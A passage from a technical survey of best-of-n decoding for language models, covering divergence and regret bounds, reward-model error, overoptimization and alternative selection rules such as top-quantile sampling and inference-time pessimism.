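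where $\pi_{n,\beta}$ is the soft best-of-n policy. The rate is 1/n, but the constant grows exponentially as β shrinks. Guaranteeing a divergence of 0.1 takes 366 draws at β = 0.2 and about 55,000 at β = 0.1. This makes sense, because a strongly tilted distribution may concentrate on responses that the base model rarely writes, and the decoder can't return a response it never drew.

The paper also has a lower bound that would make 1/n the best possible rate in general, but this bound appears to be wrong. For two equally likely responses with rewards 0 and 1, and β = 1, the divergence is 0.030 at n = 2, 0.0066 at n = 4 and 0.0015 at n = 8, falling more than fourfold each time n doubles. The error in each response's probability shrinks like 1/n, and KL divergence scales with the square of that error. The upper bound is still valid but more pessimistic than necessary.

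Geuter, Mroueh and Alvarez-Melis (2025), in *Guided Speculative Inference for Efficient Test-Time Alignment of LLMs*, try to make soft best-of-n cheaper by letting a small model write the drafts. To still aim at the large model's tilted distribution, the decoder corrects each draft's score by adding

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{large}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{small}}(y)}.$$

A draft gets a bonus if the large model assigns it a higher probability than the small model does. The large model only has to compute the probability of each draft, which is much faster than generating it.

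The correction works only if the small model can produce every response the large model can. The theorem therefore assumes that the ratio of large-model to small-model probability is bounded over all responses. The required number of drafts, n, grows with the average of this ratio under the large model. If the ratio is typically 100, the guarantee requires about 100 times as many drafts as it would if the ratio were 1.

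For rewards between 0 and 1, the required n also contains a factor of $e^{2/\beta}$. The experiments used β = 0.05 and 16 or 64 drafts per reasoning step. At that β, the theorem requires about 2 × 10¹⁸ drafts per step to get within 0.1 nats, even if the two models are identical. The experiments also had the large model write new candidates whenever the chosen draft's corrected score was too low, a fallback the theorem doesn't cover.

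With 16 drafts per step, the method still averaged 51.1% accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, between soft best-of-16 with the small model alone (49.0%) and with the large model alone (52.6%). Each step was 23% faster than with the large model, but the solutions had more steps, so the time saved per problem was closer to 10%.

### Stopping at the first good score

A decoder can also keep drawing responses until one reaches a fixed score, a method Beirami and colleagues call rewind-and-repeat. If a fraction w of base-model responses reach that score, the output follows the base model's distribution restricted to those responses. Each becomes 1/w times as likely, so the divergence is log(1/w). Without ties, the win rate is 1 − w/2. The average number of draws is 1/w.

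At the same divergence as best-of-4, the threshold has w = 0.53 and a win rate of 73.5%, compared with 80.0% for best-of-4. The threshold accepts barely passing and outstanding responses equally, which wastes divergence. But it uses only 1.9 draws on average. With an average of four draws, as many as best-of-4 uses, its win rate is 87.5%, at a divergence of 1.39.

Best-of-n gains more reward than threshold sampling for the same divergence, but less for the same computation. The better choice depends on why one wants a small divergence. When a program can check answers reliably, divergence is not much of a concern, and it is sensible to stop at the first response that reaches the threshold. The threshold is hard to set in practice, because a score that half the responses reach on one prompt may be out of reach on another, and then the decoder never stops.

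### From the score to the true reward

Getting the most reward for a given divergence matters only if the divergence measures something worth limiting. Gui's group found reason to doubt that it does when they trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model to imitate best-of-8 and compared it with models from two standard preference-training methods. At similar win rates, the other methods nearly doubled the average response length, and the estimated KL divergence did not reflect such changes well.

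The larger problem is the reward model's error. Mroueh carries the results over to the true reward $r^*$ by assuming that the reward model $\hat r$ is within ε of it on every response. The gain in true reward equals the gain in score minus the increase in the average error $\hat r-r^*$, which is at most 2ε times the total variation distance between the decoder and the base model. This distance is at most 0.47 for best-of-4. If scores are uniform ranks and ε is 0.1, the score rises by 0.30, so the true reward rises by at least 0.30 − 0.09 = 0.21.

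This guarantee requires the error to be at most ε on every response. In the earlier example with 1% bad responses, the largest error is 2, and with ε = 2 the guarantee is empty. Mroueh's formal statement is also mainly an upper bound on the true gain (the square-root ceiling plus the error term), which doesn't guarantee any improvement. A lower bound requires the further assumption that high scores are at least about as common as under a normal distribution.

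Mroueh derives an upper bound on the tilted distribution's gain in true reward. The bound subtracts a penalty for overestimation, and Mroueh offers this as an explanation of why true reward falls when people optimize too hard. But the derivation assumes that the reward model's overestimate is at least proportional to a KL divergence from the base model, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

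Inferring quality from score fails most badly when the errors are heavy-tailed. *Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa and colleagues, gives a construction that raises the average score enormously while barely changing the divergence or a bounded true reward. It works in exactly the heavy-tailed case, where the square-root ceiling no longer applies.

Threshold sampling gives an exact example of the effect. Let true quality be uniform between 0 and 1, and let the score be quality plus an independent error that exceeds t with probability 1/t² for t above 1. Average quality under the base model is 0.500. A threshold of 2 accepts half of all responses and raises average quality to 0.614. A threshold of 10 accepts one in 90, at a divergence of 4.5 nats, and average quality falls to 0.518. At a threshold of 100, the divergence is 9.2 nats and average quality is 0.502. At high thresholds, almost every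 accepted response gets in because of a huge error, and its quality barely affects its chance of acceptance. If the errors instead follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, average quality is 0.582 at every threshold above 1. With normal errors, it keeps rising with the threshold.

Best-of-n shows the same decline as n grows, but it can't reproduce Kwa's construction at a small divergence. The numerical example made certain responses 100,000 times as likely, whereas best-of-n can make a response at most n times as likely. If scores themselves follow the 1/t² law, a single draw averages 2 and best-of-64 averages 14, but other policies with the same divergence of 3.17 nats can have arbitrarily high average scores. Best-of-n is then far from optimal for the score, which is an advantage when the high scores are errors.

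## Best-of-n with an imperfect reward model

The calculations above each assumed a particular distribution for the reward model's errors: normal, exponential or 1/t². Nobody knows that distribution for a real reward model. Huang and colleagues assume only that the errors are small on average over the base model's responses, and from this they bound how far best-of-n can fall short in true reward.

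### Error and coverage

Fix one prompt, and let the true reward r* and the reward model r̂ both take values between 0 and $R_{\max}$. The reward model's squared error is

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[(\hat r(y)-r^*(y))^2\big].$$

The average runs over the base model's responses because developers typically train reward models on such responses. Sriraman and Block object that doubling every score changes ε but not the response that best-of-n picks. They count misordered pairs instead.

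The other ingredient is coverage, which depends on the comparator π*. The average coverage coefficient is

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

and the worst-case coefficient $C_\infty$ is the largest value of the same ratio over all responses. (The naming is awkward, since a large coefficient means poor coverage.) Suppose the base model solves a problem 10% of the time, and the comparator is the base model restricted to correct solutions. Every correct solution is then ten times as likely as before, so both coefficients equal 10. A comparator that always returns one particular essay has C equal to one over that essay's probability, which could easily be 10¹⁰⁰. A guarantee against that comparator would be worthless.

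The two coefficients can differ greatly. Suppose the base model gives two words equal probability at each of 200 steps, and the comparator gives them probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45. The ratio at each step is at most 1.1 and averages 1.01. Over 200 steps these multiply, so C is 7.3 while $C_\infty$ is about 190 million. The average coefficient, C, also becomes very large for long outputs, reaching about 440 million at 2,000 steps.

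Computation is again measured as the number of responses drawn and scored, which ignores how long the responses are and how much compute the reward model needs. In the group's sample-and-evaluate framework, the decoder also has access to each response's probability under the base model. Best-of-n does not use these probabilities, but the lower bounds below also apply to selection rules that do.

### A limit on every decoder

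An inaccurate reward model limits every decoder, however much it computes. Write J(π) for the average true reward of a policy. Huang and colleagues prove that for any base model, any decoder and any C from 16 up to the largest value the base model allows, there are a true reward, a reward model with error at most ε and a comparator with coverage coefficient at most C such that

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\ge\;\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon.$$

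A small example shows where √C·ε comes from. Suppose the base model produces ten responses with equal probability, and the reward model scores them all 0. One response has a true reward of 0.032, and the others have a true reward of 0. The mean squared error is 0.1 × 0.032², so ε is about 0.01. The comparator always returns the good response, so C is 10. The decoder can't tell the ten apart, so for any decoding rule, the good response could be one that the rule returns at most 10% of the time. The decoder's expected reward is then at least 0.9 × 0.032, or about 0.029, below the comparator's, which is close to √10 × 0.01.

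The general proof also starts from a reward model that scores everything 0. If the decoder's distribution is far from the base model's, the proof uses a true reward that is low on the responses the decoder favors more than the base model does, and the comparator is the base model. If the two distributions are close, the proof uses a true reward that is high on a response the base model rarely writes, and a comparator that gives that response more probability. The argument doesn't depend on sampling whole responses, so it also covers token-by-token guidance and search, provided the decoder's only information about quality comes from the reward model.

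The same group proves that a selection rule with a χ² penalty reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It also proves that any selection rule needs at least on the order of 1/ε draws to do so, or roughly 100 when ε is 0.01.

*Best-of-Majority* (2025) extends the limit to a decoder that may submit k answers and gets credit for the best. The √C·ε term shrinks to √(C/k)·ε, but the limit also includes a term for the reward model's error on the best response, and submitting more answers does not reduce this term.

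### The bound for best-of-n

For best-of-n, Huang's group proves that if n is at least a constant times C·log(R_max/ε), then

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^{(n)})\;\lesssim\;R_{\max}\frac{C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon,$$

where ≲ hides a constant factor. The first term falls as n grows, because more draws give a better chance of finding something as good as the comparator's responses. The second term rises, because a search through more draws also finds more of the reward model's mistakes.

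If we ignore the constants and the logarithm, the bound for C = 10, ε = 0.01 and a reward between 0 and 1 is 10/n + 0.01√n. It is smallest near n = 159, where the two terms are 0.063 and 0.126 and the sum is about 0.19. The limit √C·ε for the same numbers is about 0.03. At n = 10,000 the sum is slightly above 1, so the bound is vacuous, because regret cannot exceed 1.

In general, this simplified bound is smallest at n = (2C/ε)^(2/3), where it equals 3(Cε²/4)^(1/3). This minimum shrinks like ε^(2/3), while the limit shrinks like ε.

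The constants matter a good deal. For rewards between 0 and 1, the proof in the paper's appendix gives an explicit version,

$$\frac{C\log(4/\varepsilon^2)}{n}+2\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon+\varepsilon+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

With the same C and ε, this is smallest near n = 766, where it equals 0.49. The theorem therefore gives a weak but nontrivial guarantee in this example. Neither 159 nor 766 is a recommended value of n.

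### Why the bound holds

The proof compares best-of-n with a decoder that nobody could run. This imaginary decoder knows the comparator and tries to imitate it using only draws from the base model. The classical method is rejection sampling: choose a number M at least as large as $C_\infty$, and accept each draw y with probability

$$\frac{\pi^*(y)}{M\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}.$$

An accepted draw has exactly the comparator's distribution. But only one draw in M is accepted, and in the example with 200 words M would have to be 190 million.

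Approximate rejection sampling uses a smaller M and accepts with certainty wherever the formula exceeds 1. In effect it truncates the comparator, so that no response gets more than M times its base probability before renormalization. The truncation removes a total probability of

$$\sum_y\max\{\pi^*(y)-M\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y),\,0\}\;\le\;\frac{C}{M}.$$

The inequality is Markov's: a ratio that averages C exceeds M with probability at most C/M.

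Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, show that, up to logarithmic factors, C/δ draws are enough to bring the output within total variation distance δ of the comparator. They also show that for some pairs of distributions every selection rule needs nearly that many. When only the KL divergence between the comparator and the base model is known, the number of draws that suffices grows exponentially with that divergence divided by δ, which helps explain why the theory measures coverage by C.

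When M is n divided by a logarithm, the imaginary decoder almost always accepts a draw. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, its true reward is then within about C·log(4/ε²)/n of the comparator's, and this bound is the falling term. Given the same n draws, best-of-n picks the one with the highest score, so its score is at least as high as that of the draw the imaginary decoder accepts.

It remains to convert scores into true rewards, and this is where the reward model's error enters. For the imaginary decoder the conversion costs about 2√C·ε, because its responses are ones that the base model covers reasonably well. For best-of-n, the proof uses the χ² inequality given earlier, which takes one line to derive:

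$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{(n)}}|\hat r-r^*|=\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi^{(n)}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\,|\hat r-r^*|\right]\le\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi^{(n)}}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\right)^2\right]}\;\varepsilon\;\le\;\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

The equality is a change of measure, which rewrites an average over best-of-n's output as a weighted average over the base model's. The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the second holds because best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as the base model does. Mroueh's bound on the average squared ratio, n²/(2n−1), is about n/2, so using it could make the rising term almost 30% smaller, though the term would still grow like √n.

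### A better rate under worst-case coverage

If $C_\infty$ is small enough, one can set M equal to it and truncate nothing. The only remaining risk for the imaginary decoder is that it accepts none of its draws, and the probability of this falls exponentially. For n at least $C_\infty$, Huang and colleagues get

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\pi^{(n)})\;\lesssim\;R_{\max}\,e^{-n/C_\infty}+\sqrt n\,\varepsilon.$$

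A good choice of n is now only $C_\infty$ times a logarithm. With this n, the regret is at most about $\sqrt{C_\infty}\,\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor, so it shrinks in proportion to ε, as the limit does. If both coefficients are 10 and ε is 0.01, the bound without constants is smallest near n = 50, at 0.08 instead of 0.19. With the constants from the appendix, it is 0.15 instead of 0.49.

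The two coefficients are equal when answers are either right or wrong and the comparator is the base model restricted to right answers. Sriraman and Block note that well-tuned best-of-n was already optimal in this case under Huang's theory. They doubt that $C_\infty$ is a reasonable size for other kinds of reward, because responses have become so long.

### Can a better proof remove the rising term?

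It can't, because best-of-n really does lose that much in some cases. Huang's group constructs one with only three responses. Here it is for n = 100, C = 10 and ε = 0.01:

| Response | Base probability | True reward | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 10% | 1 | 0.98 |
| Trap | 0.5% | 0.9 | 1 |
| Worthless | 89.5% | 0 | 0 |

Best-of-100 has a 39% probability of drawing the trap at least once, and it always returns the trap when that happens. Its regret is therefore 0.039, compared with √n·ε = 0.1. For n = 10,000, the same construction uses a rarer and worse trap, with probability 1 in 20,000 and a true reward of 0, which gives a regret of 0.39.

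The recipe changes with n, so the curve √n·ε describes the worst case at each n separately. It doesn't predict how regret on a single prompt will change as n increases. In the table's example, regret never rises above 0.1 once n passes 100, however many more responses the decoder draws.

The falling term is also unavoidable when only the average coefficient is small. Suppose the responses are numbered from 1, and the base model writes response i with probability 3/4ⁱ. The comparator returns response i with probability 1/2ⁱ for i up to 20, and divides the remaining probability among later responses in the base model's proportions. Then C is 7.7, while $C_\infty$ is about a million. For k up to 20, the comparator returns a response numbered above k with probability 1/2ᵏ. A rule that selects from n base-model draws does so with probability at most n/4ᵏ, because at least one draw must be numbered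 above k. Suppose those responses have true reward 1, all others have 0, and 2ᵏ = 2n. The comparator's expected reward is then 1/(2n) and the selection rule's is at most 1/(4n), so the rule's regret is at least 1/(4n), even if the reward model is perfect.

The regret can be of order 1/n with few draws and of order √n·ε with many. The two are equal when n is about ε^(−2/3), where the regret is about ε^(2/3). The second half of the group's lower bound shows that for every n there is a case with a modest C in which the regret of best-of-n is at least about ε^(2/3), up to logarithms. Knowing C and ε is therefore not enough to choose an n that reaches the limit in every case. But the theorem's bad case depends on n, so someone with labeled responses to the prompt at hand might still find an n that does better.

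### Small errors on average, large errors at the top

The bound assumes that the reward model's mean squared error, averaged over the base model's samples, is at most ε². But best-of-n returns a response from roughly the top 1/n of scores. These responses make up only 1/n of the average, so their mean squared error can be as large as nε² without violating the assumption. The square root of this is √n·ε, the term in the bound that grows with n. At ε = 0.01 and n = 10,000, every response in the top 1/n could be wrong by 1, the full range of the reward, so the assumption no longer limits the error on the responses that best-of-n picks.

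For example, suppose the base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time. The reward model scores correct answers 0.999 and wrong answers 0, except for a set of worthless answers that it scores 1. The base model produces an answer from this set with probability 0.0001. Again C is 10 and ε is 0.01. By most standards this is an excellent reward model. Best-of-n returns an answer from the worthless set whenever it draws one, which happens with probability 1% at n = 100 and 63% at n = 10,000. The term √n·ε is 0.1 and 1 at these values of n.

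At n = 100 the bound is ten times too high, because the expected loss from a full-size mistake with a fixed small probability grows in proportion to n, at least until the n samples are likely to include one. Other reward models with the same C and ε behave differently. In the table's fourth column, the reward model gives a score of 1 to 1% of all responses, and the true reward of those responses is 0.9. In the last column, it makes the same mistake as in the example above but also gives correct answers a score of 1, and the decoder breaks ties at random.

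| n | 10/n + 0.01√n | Regret: rare worthless answers on top | Regret: slightly worse answers on top | Regret: rare worthless answers tied for top |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.03 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 0.010 | 0.063 | 0.001 |
| 1,000 | 0.33 | 0.095 | 0.10 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.001 |

The third and fifth columns differ only because the reward model scores correct answers 0.001 lower in one than in the other. This changes ε by less than a tenth of a percent, yet at n = 10,000 it raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 63%. The outcome depends on whether the mistakes rank above the correct answers or tie with them, which squared error barely reflects. Huang et al. acknowledge that squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may therefore be conservative.

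*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) studies a decoder like the one in the last column, which picks at random among the answers that a pass/fail checker accepts. Wrongly accepted answers lower its success rate by at most n times the checker's false-positive rate. With few samples, the decoder performs almost as well as it would with a perfect checker, but its success rate levels off as the number of samples grows.

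For scores that vary continuously, the effect of increasing n depends on whether correct or incorrect responses dominate the highest scores. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) builds its theory on this and finds that normally distributed scores can produce overoptimization when incorrect responses have the larger spread. Suppose half the responses are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and the rest have mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Best-of-2 raises accuracy from 50% to 59%. But correct and incorrect responses are equally common above a score of 2, and incorrect ones are 17 times as common above 4, so accuracy eventually falls toward zero as n grows. The paper also derives a warning criterion that uses only the scores, not labels. The criterion comes from an analysis of very large n, and the paper leaves open how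 to recognize these regimes reliably at practical values of n.

The effect also occurs outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that as n grows, best-of-n increasingly selects actions whose predicted scores are too high.

Mroueh instead assumes that no score is off by more than some fixed amount, which gives a bound with no rising term. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* connects the two assumptions with a family of error measures that runs from the mean squared error to the largest squared error on any single response. But Mroueh's stronger assumption gives no useful guarantee for the rare worthless answers, whose scores are off by 1, just as it gave none for the 1% of bad responses.

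### Choosing n in practice

The n that minimizes the bound depends on C and ε, which both vary from prompt to prompt. For example, suppose ε is 0.01 and each answer is either right or wrong. If the base model is right 80% of the time, C is 1.25 and the simplified bound is smallest at n = 40. If it is right once in 1,000 attempts, C is 1,000 and the bound is smallest at about n = 3,400, where its value is 0.88, which is nearly useless. The decoder has only the prompt, the draws and the scores, which are not enough to determine which case applies. Huang and colleagues say that it may be impossible to know where overoptimization begins, especially for an individual prompt.

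Measuring ε for a prompt is no easier. Being 95% confident that full-size mistakes have a total probability below 0.0001 requires labeling about 30,000 responses and finding no such mistake. Someone with that many labeled responses could return the best one without using the reward model.

Even exact values of C and ε don't determine the best n, because three reward models that share both values have different best choices. The first ranks rare worthless answers highest, and its regret is smallest at n = 66, where it is about 0.75%. The second ranks slightly worse answers highest, and its best n is about 45. The third has ties, and more draws never increase its regret. Choosing n = 766, which minimizes the explicit bound, would give the first model a regret of 7.4%, about ten times the minimum.

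*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives an exact condition for the n at which true reward peaks. Let r(u) be the true reward of the response at rank u when one orders responses by score from 0 to 1. The peak satisfies

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+n\log u)\,u^{n-1}\,du=0.$$

The factor 1 + n log u is negative for ranks below e^(−1/n) and positive above it. At n = 100 this threshold is 0.990, so a small increase in n shifts probability from the lower 99% of responses to the top 1%. Raising n helps as long as the top responses have higher true reward than the ones they replace. Checking this condition requires the true reward of the highest-scoring responses, which the decoder can't observe.

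A developer with some labeled data can choose n without estimating C or ε. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* proposes two rules for picking n from a fixed list. The first takes the n with the highest estimated true reward, and with enough data it finds the best value on the list. The second takes the n whose improvement over the base model has the highest lower confidence bound, and uses n = 1 if the data don't support any improvement. With high probability, the second rule does no worse than the base model. The base model is a much easier comparator to match than those in Huang's theorems, but a developer can check this guarantee with the data at hand.

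## Other targets and other selection rules

The case against best-of-n assumes that the target is average true reward and that accuracy is measured by squared error. Sriraman and Block change both assumptions and reach the opposite conclusion. Their guarantee for best-of-n still gets worse when n is too large, so they and other groups have designed rules whose guarantees hold for any number of draws.

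### Ranks instead of rewards

Sriraman and Block define regret as the comparator's win rate minus the decoder's, which is a difference in average rank. The response with the higher true reward wins each comparison.

They judge the reward model in the same way, by drawing two responses from the base model and checking whether the reward model and the true reward rank them in the same order. A reversed order counts as 1, and a tie under only one of the two rewards counts as ½. The average is the pairwise error, $\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}$. Unlike squared error, it depends only on the order of the scores.

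They measure coverage with the $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence, $\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. This is the total probability that approximate rejection sampling removes from the comparator $\pi^*$ when it caps each response at M times its base probability. It can be far smaller than the earlier bound on it, C/M, where C is the average coverage coefficient. For example, suppose the comparator returns one essay 1% of the time and the base model writes it with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. Then C is at least 10⁹⁶, but the essay adds at most 0.01 to the divergence.

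### The win-rate bound and its proof

Write W for the win rate under the true reward. The proof by Sriraman and Block shows that for every n and every M ≥ 1,

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\pi^{(n)})\;\le\;\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+(M+n)\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+e^{-n/M}.$$

Setting M to n divided by log(1/ε_pw) gives their theorem, in which regret is at most a constant times

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})+\mathcal{E}_{n/\log(1/\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}})}(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

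The proof splits the regret into three differences:

1. The comparator under the true reward, against a capped comparator under the reward model. Capping changes the win rate by at most $\mathcal{E}_M$. Switching from the true reward to the reward model costs at most Mε_pw, because capping limits every response to M times its base probability, which makes misordered pairs at most M times as common.
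2. The capped comparator against best-of-n, both under the reward model. As in the expected-reward proof, best-of-n scores at least as high as a rejection sampler that imitates the capped version. That sampler fails only if it accepts none of its n draws, which has probability at most $e^{-n/M}$.
3. Best-of-n under the reward model, against best-of-n under the true reward. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely, so this costs at most nε_pw.

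The reward model from the last section that ranks rare worthless answers, one response in 10,000, above the correct 10% has a pairwise error of about 0.00011. With M = 10, the bound is smallest near n = 68, where it is 0.010 and the actual regret is 0.004. When answers are either right or wrong, win-rate regret is half of expected-reward regret, so the last section's best explicit bound of 0.15 corresponds to 0.075 here. For full-size mistakes with total probability p, the squared-error bound grows like √(np), while the pairwise bound grows like np, which is much smaller as long as mistakes are unlikely to appear among the draws.

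No rule based only on sampling and scoring can improve on this by more than a logarithmic factor in the worst case. Sriraman and Block prove that for every such rule there are a true reward, a reward model with pairwise error at most ε, and a comparator for which the regret is at least

$$\tfrac16\,\inf_{M\ge1}\{M\varepsilon+\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\}.$$

The construction uses a reward model that scores everything 0. The responses whose probability a decoder more than doubles have a total base probability of at most one half. From the remaining responses, the construction picks a set with base probability ε and makes only those responses good. With ε = 0.001, the decoder returns a good response at most 0.2% of the time. A comparator that makes the set 100 times as likely as the base model does returns a good response 10% of the time, so the win-rate regret is at least 0.049.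 The proof assumes that no single response has positive probability, which is never strictly true of a language model but is close to true for long texts.

Best-of-n also uses samples efficiently. If good responses make up a fraction 1/M of the base model's output, any selection rule needs roughly M log(1/δ) samples to reduce regret to δ, even with a perfect reward model. For M = 10 and δ = 0.01, the exact minimum is 38 samples.

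### Why both verdicts hold

Both theories have a term that falls like C/n as the number of draws n grows, but the term that rises is nε_pw in one and √n·ε in the other. Balancing C/n against nε_pw gives a regret of order √(C·ε_pw), and no rule can improve on that order in the worst case. Balancing C/n against √n·ε gives a regret of order ε^(2/3), which is worse than the √C·ε that other rules can reach.

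Best-of-n's failures under squared error involve small reward-model mistakes that reverse the order of the top responses. In the last section's three-response example, the trap is only slightly worse than the good response. The squared error is therefore about 0.0001, but the pairwise error is 0.001, because pairwise error counts a narrow misordering as much as a wide one. For this example at n = 100, the win-rate theorem allows a regret of 0.11, and the actual win-rate regret is 0.02. The theorem is consistent with the earlier lower bound because pairwise error penalizes the mistakes behind that bound more heavily than squared error does.

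Near-ties reverse the comparison between squared error and pairwise error. Sriraman and Block describe a case in which half the responses are excellent and the rest are nearly tied with one another. The reward model's scores are off by a tiny amount ε in a random direction. Its squared error is ε², which can be arbitrarily small, but its pairwise error is at least 1/16 because it orders the nearly tied responses at random. Misordering those responses loses almost no value, yet the win-rate bound exceeds 1 from n = 15. For a reward model that misorders a quarter of all pairs, the bound gives no guarantee beyond n = 2.

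Win rates are also insensitive to how bad a rare failure is. If a decoder gives a bad answer once in 1,000 prompts, those answers lower its win rate by at most 0.001, whether they contain a clumsy sentence or recommend a lethal dose. They also compress differences among the best responses. Any two responses in the top 1% differ in win rate by at most 0.01, so a regret of 0.01 may be the whole difference between a good proof and a brilliant one. Average reward reflects both kinds of difference, but only if the size of a reward difference is meaningful. The win rate seems the better target for everyday chat, where people state preferences and few answers are dangerous, but it is a poor target for medical or security questions.

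The guarantee also depends on the opponent. Benchmarks such as AlpacaEval measure win rate against a fixed strong model instead of the base model. The bound then multiplies the reward model's error by L, the largest ratio of the opponent's probability for a response to the base model's. Small differences between two models compound over hundreds of tokens, so L could be large enough to make the guarantee useless.

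### Credit for the best of k answers

Pass@k credits a decoder with the best of its k answers. Best-of-n extends to this target by submitting the k highest-scoring answers, but more draws can still lower performance. In the example with rare worthless answers, 100,000 draws contain about ten of them, and with k = 4, worthless answers fill all four places 99% of the time.

*Best-of-Majority* adds a filter. The decoder draws n answers, discards those that occur too rarely among the draws, and submits the k highest-scoring answers that remain. Suppose the best answer has base probability 1/C, and the decoder keeps answers whose frequency is not much below 1/C. With somewhat more than C draws, every surviving answer very likely has a base probability of at least 1/(2C). If the decoder leaves out the best answer, all k submitted answers scored at least as high. The base-weighted sum of their squared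 errors is at most ε², so at least one of them has an error of at most √(2C/k)·ε. The regret is therefore at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2C}{k}}\;\varepsilon\;+\;\text{the error on the best answer}.$$

This matches the lower bound for pass@k up to a constant, which makes the rule minimax optimal. Extra draws do not weaken the guarantee. For C = 10 and ε = 0.01, the part that depends on k falls from 0.045 at k = 1 to 0.022 at k = 4.

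The rule requires tuning a frequency threshold, and the right value depends on the unknown probability of the best answer. It also needs answers that recur, so it suits mathematics problems with short final answers but not essays, which almost never repeat across samples.

### Capping the change separately from n

In best-of-n, n sets both the amount of computation and the largest factor by which a response can become more likely. The top-quantile rule separates the two. The decoder draws n responses, keeps the top ⌈n/M⌉ by score, and returns one of those at random. Increasing n estimates the score cutoff more precisely, but no response becomes more than M times as likely.

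Sriraman and Block derive the rule from an objective that pays for score and charges $R_{\max}$ for every unit of $\mathcal{E}_M$-divergence. Probability moved above the cap can't earn more than $R_{\max}$, so the best policy fills the highest-scoring responses up to the cap and gives the others nothing. Their proof yields

$$W(\pi^*)-W(\hat\pi_M)\;\lesssim\;\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^*\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+M\,\varepsilon_{\mathrm{pw}}+\frac1n.$$

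The error term contains M instead of n. In the example with rare worthless answers, the rule with M = 10 returns a worthless answer about 0.1% of the time, however large n becomes, while best-of-10,000 returns one 63% of the time.

The guarantee is monotone, meaning that the guaranteed minimum does not fall as n grows, but actual performance can fall. For scores without ties, the rule's win rate under the reward model is exactly 1 − (k+1)/(2(n+1)), where k = ⌈n/M⌉. With M = 10, the win rate is 0.909 at n = 10 and 0.875 at n = 11, because the eleventh draw makes the rule choose between two responses instead of taking the best one. The win rate approaches 0.95 as n grows. The drop at n = 11 occurs even with a perfect reward model.

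M should be tuned to roughly match how rare good responses are. In the example, M = 5 makes half the returned answers wrong, because the top fifth of responses contains as many wrong answers as right ones. M = 1,000 makes a tenth of the returned answers worthless. Against an opponent other than the base model, the 1/n term becomes √(M/n), because the opponent's responses may cluster around the cutoff.

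### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues replace the cap with a penalty. Their rule, InferenceTimePessimism, aims for the policy that maximizes average score minus β times the χ²-divergence, which they define as

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}-1\right)^2\right].$$

Setting the derivative of this objective to zero makes the probability ratio linear in the score. The best policy multiplies each base probability by

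$$w(y)=\frac{\max\{\hat r(y)-\lambda,\,0\}}{\beta},$$

where the cutoff λ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Responses that score below λ get nothing. The rule approximates this policy as follows:

1. Draw n responses, score them, and find the cutoff λ for which the weights average 1 over these draws. After sorting the scores, a single pass is enough.
2. Draw another n responses and consider them in turn. Accept each with probability w(y) divided by its largest possible value, which simplifies to (r̂(y) − λ)/(R_max − λ) for scores above λ.
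3. Return the first accepted response. If the decoder accepts none, it returns one further draw from the base model.

With β = 0.0032 in the running example, the cutoff is about 0.967. The rule never accepts a wrong answer that scores 0. It accepts 97% of correct answers, which score 0.999, and all worthless answers, which score 1. Worthless answers still make up only 0.1% of the output because they are rarely drawn.

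The theorem requires n to be at least a constant times (R_max/β)·log(R_max/(βε)), and then bounds regret in expected true reward:

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\beta C+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{\beta}.$$

For the exact penalized policy π, the argument is short. Let C(π) be its own average probability ratio. Converting between score and true reward costs at most √C·ε for the comparator and √C(π)·ε for π. Because π maximizes the penalized score, its score is at most β(C − C(π))/2 below the comparator's. Altogether, the regret is at most

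$$\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\left[\sqrt{C(\pi)}\,\varepsilon-\frac{\beta\,C(\pi)}{2}\right]\;\le\;\sqrt C\,\varepsilon+\frac{\beta C}{2}+\frac{\varepsilon^2}{2\beta}.$$

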